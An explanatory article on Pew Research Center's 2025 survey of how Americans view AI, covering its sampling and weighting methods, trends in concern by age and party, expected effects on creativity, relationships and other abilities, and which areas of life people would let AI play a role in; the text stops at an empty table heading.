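# Pew Research Center's September 2025 report on AI's impact on people and society

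## How was the survey done, and has concern about AI grown?

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, is based on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults about artificial intelligence (AI). The Pew Research Center, a polling and research organization in Washington, DC, ran the survey and published the report on September 17, 2025. Half of respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% said they were more excited than concerned. More people expected AI to damage human abilities such as creative thinking than to improve them. Most wanted AI to have no role in religious advice or matchmaking, though majorities accepted it for jobs like weather forecasting. Because the survey measured opinion, it can't show whether AI actually weakens creativity.

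Pew describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonadvocacy "fact tank" and takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit that is also its primary funder. Pew has repeated some of its AI questions since 2021 or 2022 and ran more surveys in February and June 2026, so readers can compare several of the 2025 figures with earlier and later ones.

### How Pew found its respondents

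Everyone who answered belongs to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing group of US adults who take its surveys regularly. Nobody can sign up for the panel. Since 2018, Pew has drawn a random sample of home addresses from a US Postal Service file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mailed each household a letter and a small incentive. It then invites the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the household's most eager member can't simply volunteer. Polls that anyone can join can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, the figure was 3%.

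For the 2025 survey, Pew sampled 5,737 panelists, and 5,023 of them completed it between June 9 and 15, a response rate of 88%. The research firm SSRS conducted 4,842 of the interviews online and 181 by telephone, in English and Spanish. Respondents received between $5 and $20, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Pew excluded three other people whose answers looked careless.

That 88% covers only people who had already agreed to take surveys. Pew puts the cumulative response rate, counted from first contact, at 3%. Of the people first approached, 11% answered the recruitment survey, and 73% of those then invited to the panel agreed to join. Of those who agreed, 34% were still active when the June survey began, and 88% of the active panelists in the sample responded. Multiplying these rounded rates gives about 2.4%. Pew's figure is presumably higher because it uses unrounded rates.

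Pew corrects for this, at least in part, by weighting the responses. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 15% of respondents, Pew counts each respondent in that group as 20/15, or about 1.33 people, and counts members of overrepresented groups as less than one. It weights by many characteristics at once, including age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, religion, party, frequency of internet use, volunteering, and turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting also scales down the responses of Asian Americans, whom Pew oversampled so it could report on them separately.

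Weighting cannot correct for differences between the people in a group who join the panel and those who don't. Suppose that among women in their fifties without a degree, those who distrust technology are less willing to join a panel that runs mostly online. Those who do join will then be less worried about AI than the group as a whole, and counting each of them more heavily won't fix that. Weighting on internet use probably corrects some of this bias. Pew has no official statistic on attitudes to AI to check the rest against, so nobody knows the size or direction of any remaining bias. But a roughly constant bias would distort the level of concern more than the trend, so the comparisons over time are somewhat more reliable than any single percentage.

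### Margins of error and bases

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. Pew states it at the 95% confidence level, which means that if Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 samples would land within that distance of the figure for all adults, leaving aside other kinds of error. For the full sample the margin is 1.6 percentage points, so a reported 50% means roughly 48.4% to 51.6%. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of *n* people, 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), would give about 1.4 points. The extra 0.2 points come mostly from weighting, because counting some people more than others makes the estimates less precise.

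Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The margin is 4.2 points for the 761 respondents under 30. Pew also randomly split its respondents into halves of 2,505 and 2,518 people and asked each half some questions that the other half did not get. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so each half's margin is about 1.4 times the full sample's 1.6 points, or roughly 2.3 points. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar margin, 2.2 points, for a group of 2,502 people in Pew's February 2026 survey.

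Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, made it out to be a smaller deal, or described it about right. The share answering "smaller" is 36% in the report but 38% in the topline, the table of exact question wordings and answers issued with it. The figures differ because they are percentages of different groups. Pew put the question only to the 4,831 respondents who had heard at least a little about AI, and 38% of them chose "smaller." The other 5% of adults had heard nothing about AI, so the share of all adults is 0.95 × 38%, or 36%.

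A difference of two percentage points hardly matters here, but the gap can be large when a percentage is based on a narrower group. In the February 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users said they use chatbots for medical advice, which is only 20% of all adults because about half of adults don't use chatbots.

### Six readings of concern

Pew has asked in six surveys whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The topline from Pew Research Center (2026) lists all six.

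| Fieldwork | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2025 report puts concern at 50%, "up from 37% in 2021," but the rise was not steady. Concern rose 14 points in the seven and a half months between the December 2022 and summer 2023 surveys, and has stayed within a two-point band since. The two latest surveys do not show a new rise. The 2026 survey was smaller, with 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Its result differs from the previous one by 2 points, which is within the margin of about 2.4 points for the difference between two independent surveys, √(1.6²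 + 1.8²).

In 2021, Pew worded the question differently from the rest of the series, opening with a one-sentence definition and using "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)." This might have moved the 2021 figure a little, but it cannot account for the jump, because the surveys just before and after the jump used the same wording.

Tech Brew (2025), a technology news outlet, links the rise to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The link is plausible, but Pew's December 2022 survey, which produced the 38% figure, began about two weeks after the release, so only the 2021 figure measures opinion before ChatGPT. The December survey was still early, when 26% of adults had heard a lot about AI. Even in July 2023, only 18% had ever used ChatGPT, so most of the people who changed their minds in those months did not do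 so because of their own experience with it. Pew's data cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything else people read and heard about AI in the same period.

Greater awareness of AI does not alone explain the rise in concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that the share mainly concerned rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned in both years, so growth in their numbers alone would have lowered the overall share.

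The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. It was 48% in February 2026, though Pew had by then removed a sentence defining AI from the question. Concern about AI barely changed over those years.

### Age, party and use

Behind the flat total, some groups moved a good deal. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share more concerned than excited in each age group:

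| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023, adults under 30 were 17 percentage points less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about AI, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely. Concern had risen in the younger group and fallen in the older one, and these changes largely cancelled out in the total. The rise among adults under 30 from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 looks real. The margin of error was 4.2 points in 2025 and perhaps 5 in the smaller 2026 sample, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 6.5 points. Young adults have also become more pessimistic about AI in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam,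 Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the June 2026 survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected it to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022.

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain this well, since 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Expectations about jobs may be part of the explanation. Among adults under 30, 73% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, up from 61% in 2024, but Pew has not shown that one belief causes the other.

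Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned in June 2025, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Two years earlier, the figures were about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. The convergence attracted attention as a rare case of agreement between the parties, but it ended within a year. In June 2026, as Roser notes, the figures were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap on a different question in a September 2026 poll, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

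Concern also varies with how often people say they interact with AI. In the 2025 survey, 42% of people who said they interact with it several times a day or more were mainly concerned, compared with 62% of those who do so less than several times a week. These figures cannot show that using AI reduces concern, because worried people may well be avoiding it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who do not use chatbots why not, 54% named worry about their personal information as a major reason and 45% named distrust of the answers.

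Education also complicates the comparison. Americans with postgraduate degrees are more than twice as likely as those with a high school education or less to interact with AI several times a day (46% against 20%), and they are less concerned about it (43% against 54%). Some of the apparent effect of AI use may therefore come from schooling, income or the kind of work people do. The measure of use is also imprecise, because Pew asks for "just your impression" and much AI works unnoticed inside other products.

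The trend also doesn't support the theory that using AI makes people less concerned about it. The share of adults who interact with AI several times a day or more rose from 27% in December 2022 to 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026, but Americans overall did not become less concerned after 2023. A proper test would follow the same people as they took up AI, which a standing panel makes possible, or assign some people to use it and others not.

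Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 34% of people across those countries were mainly concerned, compared with about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

### Is it too early to ask?

The figures above may not reflect settled opinions, since most people have given AI little thought and many have barely used it. Rob Wiblin, a host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, raised this objection with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society and co-wrote the report. Yam answered that 95% of adults have heard at least a little about AI, and that Pew asks about broad attitudes in plain words, avoiding terms like "algorithmic bias." Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and on some questions around a fifth of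 people choose it. Yam compared them to undecided voters, whose views could still move in either direction. Early polls also give a baseline for measuring change. Pew can describe how internet use spread because it was already asking about it in the 1990s, when about 40% of adults were online.

This is a fair defense of much of the survey, including the abilities question, on which 16% to 20% said they were not sure. It is weaker for the concern question, which has no "not sure" option. Only 1% of respondents left that question blank in 2025, and some of the 38% who answered "equally concerned and excited" may have had no real view. In addition, 48% of adults said they had heard only "a little" about AI, which is weak evidence that they had a real view.

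The pattern of the answers is better evidence that they reflect real opinions. Random answers could produce a flat line, but not a 14-point jump followed by three years of stability, or a rise among the young alongside a fall among the middle-aged. If worry were only a reaction to the unfamiliar, it should also have faded as awareness grew. The objection is still a reason for caution about the future, because opinion that moved so far in under eight months could do so again.

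Opinions that people make up on the spot also tend to change with the wording of the question, but the overall direction of opinion on AI has not. Roser compared five US surveys from 2026, each with a random sample and its own question. In all five, negative views outnumbered positive ones, though the size of the negative share varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when offered one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

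## What do Americans expect AI to do to creativity, relationships and other abilities?

The concern question measures a general feeling about AI, without showing what people think AI will do. The 2025 survey also had a more specific question. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in society will impact people's ability" to think creatively, form meaningful relationships with other people, make difficult decisions and solve problems. For each ability, respondents could say that AI will make people better at it, worse at it, or neither, or that they were not sure. Pew put this abilities question to the full sample, with the four items in random order. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), the topline for the survey, gives all the answers:

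| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither better nor worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Form meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Make difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solve problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

More Americans expected AI to worsen each ability than to improve it, but the margins varied widely. Among those who chose either "better" or "worse," 91% said "worse" for relationships, compared with 77% for creativity, 68% for difficult decisions and 57% for problem-solving. Creativity is the only ability that a clear majority of all adults expected AI to harm. On relationships, 45% expected no change or were not sure. About six in ten adults did not predict harm to decision-making or problem-solving.

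The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A student who can solve harder problems with a chatbot, but fewer without one, has become better at problem-solving in one sense and worse in another. Pew let respondents decide which sense to use and set no date by which the change would happen. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew often leaves terms undefined on purpose to learn how people interpret them. That is reasonable for measuring attitudes, but it makes the answers hard to check as predictions.

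In a separate question closer to the second sense, Pew asked how concerned respondents were that using AI will make people worse at doing things on their own. 51% were extremely or very concerned, 31% were somewhat concerned, and 11% were not too concerned or not at all concerned. Pew also asked about the opposite worry, that people will miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. On that question, 21% were highly concerned and 40% had little or no concern. White adults were the most likely to have little or no concern about missed opportunities, at 47%, compared with 30% of Asian, 27% of Hispanic and 26% of Black adults.

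### Risks and benefits

Respondents also rated AI's risks and benefits for society on a five-point scale from very high to very low. Fifty-seven percent rated the risks high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that high. The most common rating for the benefits was "medium," at 41%. Only 6% rated the risks low.

Kennedy and colleagues report that 15% of adults rated both the benefits and the risks of AI as high, which is roughly three in five of those who rated the benefits high. Americans with postgraduate degrees were more likely than those with a high school education or less to rate the risks high (61% against 51%) and the benefits high (33% against 20%), and much less likely to be unsure about either. They were also less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, so a high risk rating does not necessarily mean that someone is gloomy about AI overall.

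### Reasons in people's own words

Pew followed the ratings with open-ended questions and sorted the answers into categories. One half of the sample was asked to explain their ratings of the risks, and the other half their ratings of the benefits. Pew asked only people who had given a high or low rating, not those who chose "medium" or were unsure.

The largest group, 1,515 people, explained why they rated the risks as high. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Because 57% of adults rated the risks as high, that is about 15% of all adults (0.57 × 27%). The last column below shows the same calculation for the other main reasons.

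| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Makes information less accurate | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of human control over AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 5% |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% | 3% |

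These shares overlap, since one answer could fall into several categories, and 16% of the group wrote nothing. The last column is a minimum because someone who rated the risks "medium" might well worry about eroded abilities but had no chance to write that down.

The top category, "human abilities and connections", is narrower than its label suggests. Most of it comes from the 22% of those who rated the risks high who said that AI makes us too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 4% mentioned harm to education, art or artists, and 3% said that AI makes us less human in general. Only 2% mentioned the loss of social connection, and 1% mentioned creativity. One woman in her thirties wrote that people tend to take the easiest path, and that overcoming obstacles is essential to forming character. A schoolteacher worried that children would use AI to avoid the difficulty that real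 learning requires.

Although 53% of adults expect AI to make people less creative, hardly anyone volunteers this as a danger. Pew asked for the main reason people rated the risks high, and a belief can be common without being anyone's chief worry. Some people who wrote about "thinking" probably had creative thinking in mind too. Asking directly about creativity also draws opinions from people who had never considered it. Similarly, only 1% of those who rated the benefits high mentioned increased creativity. Their most common reason was efficiency (41%), followed by expanded human and technological abilities (23%), which included advances in health, medicine and science (13%).

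Among the 421 people who explained why they rated the benefits as low, 32% cited eroded abilities and connections, again mostly dependence and laziness.

### Did the survey prompt these answers?

The order of the questions may have influenced the most common reason people gave for their risk rating, which is close to an idea Pew had raised a minute or so earlier. Pew Research Center's *Final Questionnaire* (2025) shows that every respondent answered the item about people getting worse at doing things on their own immediately before the risk and benefit ratings. About half of those in the risk half-sample then rated the risks and gave their reason straight away, while the others rated the benefits first.

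Earlier questions could also have made answers in the next two categories more common. Respondents had already said whether they could tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work, and how much control they had over AI in their own lives. None of the earlier AI questions mentioned jobs, and few people named job loss. Yet *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of adults were extremely or very concerned about job loss when asked directly in August 2024.

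This doesn't prove that the question order mattered. Answers like the teacher's are too specific to just repeat an earlier question, and dependence on machines is an old worry that people could easily think of themselves. The abilities question came later, so it cannot have prompted these answers. Pew could find out whether the order mattered by asking a random half of respondents the open-ended question first. The existing data allow a weaker test. Pew randomized and recorded the order of the two concern items, so researchers could check whether people who saw the "on their own" item last were more likely to write about dependence. Without such a test, we can conclude from the 27% that many people take this worry seriously, but not that it is the first danger they would think of.

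### Why young adults expect more harm

In 2025, adults under 30 were less likely than those 65 and older to be more concerned than excited about AI, but far more likely to expect it to damage creativity (61% vs. 42%) and relationships (58% vs. 40%). They were also more likely to be highly concerned about people's ability to do things on their own (57% vs. 46%). These gaps are larger than the margin of error for a difference between the two age groups, which is about 5 points.

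This is partly because people answering the concern question had to weigh concern against excitement. McClain and Park show that 39% of each group felt both equally, but 14% of the young were mainly excited, compared with 4% of the oldest group, so fewer of the young were "more concerned." A 25-year-old can look forward to AI's effects on medicine, for example, and still think it will make people less creative.

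Older adults were also more often unsure about AI's effects on abilities. The concern question doesn't offer that answer, so an older person who is vaguely uneasy might choose "more concerned" there and "not sure" on creativity. Pew's February 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In that survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and older (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). But 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger. Excluding the unsure, the figures are 52% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. Uncertainty among older people accounts for some of the age difference on that question, but not all of it.

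Experience with chatbots may also help explain why young adults expect more harm than older people do. They use chatbots more, and many have watched classmates use them for schoolwork. Pew has not tested this explanation.

### Chatbots and one's own life

People are more positive about what chatbots do for them personally. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,605 respondents who use chatbots whether this helps or hurts five aspects of their lives:

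| Effect on the user | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed you are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| How creative you are | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| How happy you are | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Your relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

In 2026, chatbot users who saw a benefit to their creativity outnumbered those who saw harm by about two to one, whereas in 2025 adults in general had expected AI to harm creativity by more than three to one. This doesn't mean that Americans changed their minds in eight months, because adults in 2025 were asked how AI will affect people in general, while only chatbot users were asked in 2026 how chatbots affect them now. People who found chatbots harmful may already have stopped using them. Those who expect AI to weaken relationships might also have other kinds of AI in mind, such as the kind that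 selects posts on social media or future companions that few people have yet tried.

In the same survey, people were less negative about AI's impact on themselves than on society, even though the questions were otherwise the same. Pew asked all respondents about AI's impact on each over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one, a gap of 24 points. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one, a gap of 8 points. Respondents were also more likely to answer "not sure" about themselves (19%) than about society (13%).

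More than a fifth of chatbot users think chatbots make them less creative. Among all adults under 30, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it. About a third of that age group doesn't use chatbots, so this works out to roughly 38% and 30% of young users. Among users 65 and older, about 43% saw a benefit and only 9% saw harm. Young people's pessimism about creativity thus extends, in a milder form, to their own experience. All of these answers are self-assessments, and someone who produces more ideas with a chatbot may feel more creative whether or not they could have produced them alone.

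### What AI insiders worry about

Rob Wiblin was more surprised by the erosion of abilities and connections than by any other reason respondents gave for rating the risks high. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said experts talk mostly about misuse, loss of control, inaccurate information and perhaps job loss. He thought most people who build AI systems hope to empower people, and said working with AI had left him more mentally active than ever. The public's fear made more sense to him when he imagined his own child growing up with an AI that could always do the task better.

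Yam saw less of a contradiction. She said people can believe that AI helps to solve problems without wanting it to do the whole job. She also pointed to the many respondents who expected no effect or were unsure. On loss of control, she noted that a fair number of written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and suggested that films had prepared people to fear AI long before they could use it.

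Pew's comparison of the public with experts supports only part of Wiblin's contrast. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts in 2024, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Because no complete list of AI experts exists, the results describe only those who responded. Of these experts, 37% were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups had similar levels of concern about inaccurate information (70% of experts and 66% of the public), but the public was far more worried about job loss (56%, compared with 25% of experts).

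Loss of control was the third most common reason people gave for rating AI's risks high, so the fear isn't limited to insiders either. About half of these answers concerned AI taking over (9%), and the rest a lack of control over AI (8%). One man in his sixties, for example, expected society to be too slow to regulate it.

### What experiments have found

Experiments give some support to the fear of dependence. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers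 learn an unfamiliar coding library with or without AI help. Those with help averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, against 67% for the others. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on creativity with 1,100 participants in total. AI help could improve people's performance while they had it, but those who had used it tended to do worse than others once everyone worked alone. These experiments measured short-term effects on particular tasks, so they show that the harm Americans expect is possible, but not that it will be widespread. The results for the hint-giving version also suggest that the harm depends largely on how people use AI.

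The evidence on relationships is more mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialized less. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot. Neither study tested whether people became worse at forming relationships, which half of Americans expect.

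## How much control do Americans want, and what would they let AI decide?

Besides asking about AI's risks to society, Pew put two questions about control in people's own lives to the full sample in 2025. One was how much control people think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life." The other was whether they are comfortable with the control they have or would "like more control over how AI is used in my life." Pew had asked both in August 2024 with the same wording, and Pew Research Center's topline gives the answers side by side:

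| | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Control people think they have** | | |
| A great deal or quite a bit | 14% | 13% |
| Some | 27% | 30% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 57% |
| **Feeling about that control** | | |
| Would like more | 55% | 61% |
| Comfortable with the amount | 19% | 17% |
| Not sure | 26% | 21% |

The share who felt they had little or no control fell by two points, which is within the margin of error for a difference between the two surveys (about 2.3 points). The growing demand for control therefore came mostly from a fall in the share who were unsure, not from a growing sense of having lost control. Among people who gave a definite answer, 74% wanted more control in 2024 and 78% in 2025, a smaller rise than in the headline figures.

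Pew did not ask what people would give up for more control, and it is easy to want more of something when you don't have to give anything up for it. Pew also did not ask what kind of control they had in mind, which could be an off switch, a say over their data, or stricter laws. Control over data is probably part of it, since 71% of adults in the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure.

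Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to feel they lack control, but no more likely to want more of it. In the appendix to the 2025 report, Kennedy and colleagues show that 74% of adults 65 and older felt they had little or no control, compared with 42% of those under 30, yet 59% of each group wanted more. Younger adults were more often comfortable with the control they had (29%, compared with 7% of the oldest group), while the oldest were more often unsure (32%, compared with 12%). Republicans (61%) and Democrats (63%) were about equally likely to want more control.

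Pew also asked its sample of AI experts both questions in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the experts felt they had little or no control, compared with 59% of the public that year. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control, which Pew presents as common ground. But the experts were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38% against 19%), and only 4% of them were unsure, compared with 26% of the public. Excluding those who were unsure, 60% of experts and 74% of the public wanted more control, a wider gap than the overall figures suggest. Still, since most of these experts wanted more control, unfamiliarity with AI can't be the only reason people want it.

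### Accepting help from AI

After the control questions, Pew asked how much people would be willing to let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks and activities. Overall, 73% would accept at least a little help, with 13% choosing "a lot" and 60% choosing "a little." The other 27% chose "not at all." Pew did not offer a "not sure" option, so some people without a clear view may have chosen "a little."

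Since 73% of adults would accept help from AI and 61% want more control, at least 34% gave both answers, and the true overlap is probably larger. Americans with postgraduate degrees were among the most willing to accept help. Only 14% of them refused any help, and 69% wanted more control. Among those with a high school education or less, 36% refused any help and 51% wanted more control.

These answers are compatible because people can choose when to take help. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals decides when to start, what to accept and when to stop, but may have no say in whether an employer uses AI to screen job applications. Yam similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that people have to opt in to a phone or a web browser but often encounter AI without knowing it. She cited a 2022 Pew survey in which only about three in ten adults recognized AI in all six everyday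 uses listed, including fitness trackers and spam detection.

### Ten areas of life

Pew asked how big a role AI should play in ten areas, but asked each respondent about only five. Half the sample was asked about weather, benefits fraud, medicines, governing and love, and the other half about the rest.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
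| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support to people | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
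| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

Americans' support for giving AI at least a small role ranged from 74% for weather forecasting to 11% for religious advice. No more than 35% wanted AI to play a big role in any one area.

Education made a large difference to some answers. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% wanted AI to have at least a small role in developing medicines and 88% in forecasting the weather. Among those with a high school education or less, the figures were 52% and 62%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, though the nearly half of the less educated group who didn't favor a role for AI in developing medicines includes people who were unsure as well as people who were opposed. That group was also much more often unsure on other questions, such as the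 one about wanting control (31%, compared with 16% of postgraduates). But majorities at every level of education wanted AI to have no role in matchmaking.

Wiblin was puzzled that 12% of adults wanted no AI in weather forecasting, and wondered how they thought forecasts were made now. He and Yam both suspected that many people had never thought about the question. Yam added that people with more education tend to know more about AI and find it easier to imagine an algorithm analyzing weather data.

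### How personal the task is and how much is at stake

Yam said Pew chose areas that differ in how personal they are and how much depends on getting them right. A wrong weather forecast does little harm to most people, though it might matter more to a farmer, while advice about faith in God is deeply personal. She said the results showed that Americans are open to AI for work with large amounts of data but resist it in personal matters.

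This fits the top and bottom of the table well but the middle less so. 61% would give AI at least a small role in identifying criminal suspects, even though a mistake could put an innocent person in prison. Wiblin, who worries about governments using AI for mass surveillance, was surprised that the public seemed so comfortable with this use. Respondents may have pictured themselves as victims of crime rather than suspects, in which case the task would not have felt personal. Similarly, 66% accepted a role for AI in developing new medicines, though a bad medicine can do great harm.

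The responses on mental health support are harder to explain. It is as personal as matchmaking and mistakes can be more serious, but 46% accepted at least a small role for AI, compared with 19% for matchmaking. Acceptance was also higher than for jury selection or governing, neither of which is intimate. Wiblin thought the 36% who wanted no role for AI were making a big mistake, while Yam said that someone in public health had been amazed that so many people would accept any role. "Support" can mean anything from a breathing exercise to therapy, so people who answered differently may have had different uses in mind. Gottfried and colleagues found in 2026 that 10% of American adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

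The wording of the items suggests another explanation. In the five most accepted areas, AI would forecast, search, develop or identify, and a person could check the result before acting on it. In the four least accepted, it would select, decide, judge or advise, which sound more like taking a person's place. Mental health support falls between the two groups in both wording and popularity. This explanation accounts for support for AI identifying crime suspects better than Yam's, since detectives can investigate a name before anyone makes an arrest. But it comes from looking at the results of only ten items, and Pew changed the topic along with the verb each time. A better test would keep the topic the same, for example by asking one group about AI "suggesting" jurors and another about AI "selecting" them.

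### Playing a role and making the decision

The same ambiguity affects the 60% who want AI to play no role in making decisions about how to govern the country. Wiblin could not tell whether they objected to officials getting any help from AI or only to AI making the final decision. He found the second objection much easier to understand. Someone who would let a government analyst summarize public comments with a chatbot could still answer "no role at all," because summarizing comments is not deciding how to govern. Yam said that people too often argue about whether AI should do a task, when it could also assist the humans who make the decisions. The role question doesn't distinguish assisting from deciding, so the 60% is a poor guide to how many people oppose AI as an assistant in government.

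The question about matchmaking has a similar problem. Wiblin thought of dating apps, which already use people's answers to estimate compatibility, and doubted that many people would find such an app unacceptable. Yam replied that Pew had not mentioned apps, and that someone who would never use one might imagine something more like a robot predicting their feelings. The 66% who said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love may therefore include people who are happy to use dating apps.

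### Trusting AI with important decisions

Pew also asked more directly about handing over decisions, with a question on whether AI would ever reach a stage at which people would trust it to make important decisions for them. The answers are in the topline, but Kennedy and colleagues do not discuss them in the report. The table compares them with the answers from 2024, when McClain and colleagues also asked the experts.

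| Would ever trust AI with important decisions | Public, 2024 | Public, 2025 | AI experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13% | 13% | 51% |
| No | 63% | 54% | 33% |
| Not sure | 23% | 33% | 15% |

The share answering "no" fell by 9 points in ten months, well beyond the margin of error, but the share who expected to trust AI did not grow. Because the question included the word "ever," answering "no" meant ruling out every future version of AI. Some people may have seen AI improve and become less certain of that answer without becoming more willing to rely on AI. A general increase in uncertainty is a less likely explanation, because the share who were unsure whether they wanted more control fell over the same period.

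Question order may also have contributed to the change. In the 2024 topline, this question comes soon after one comparing AI with people at eight jobs, including medical diagnosis and hiring. In 2025 it follows the ratings of AI's risks and benefits for society. Another survey with the same preceding questions as in 2025 would help show whether the change is real.

About half of the experts expected to trust AI with important decisions one day, and more than half wanted more control over AI in their lives. These views are compatible, since someone can be glad to let AI make some decisions and still want to choose which ones. Men were more willing than women to trust AI with important decisions, both among the public (18% against 9%) and among the experts (58% against 30%).

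### A loan and a medical treatment

Pew also asked how people would react to seven situations involving AI. In two of them, AI influenced a decision about the respondent. In one, the respondent applies for a loan and learns that an AI program will decide the outcome. In the other, a doctor offers a promising treatment, and the respondent later discovers that AI had recommended it. The same half of the sample answered both questions.

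| | More negative or worse | More positive or better | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
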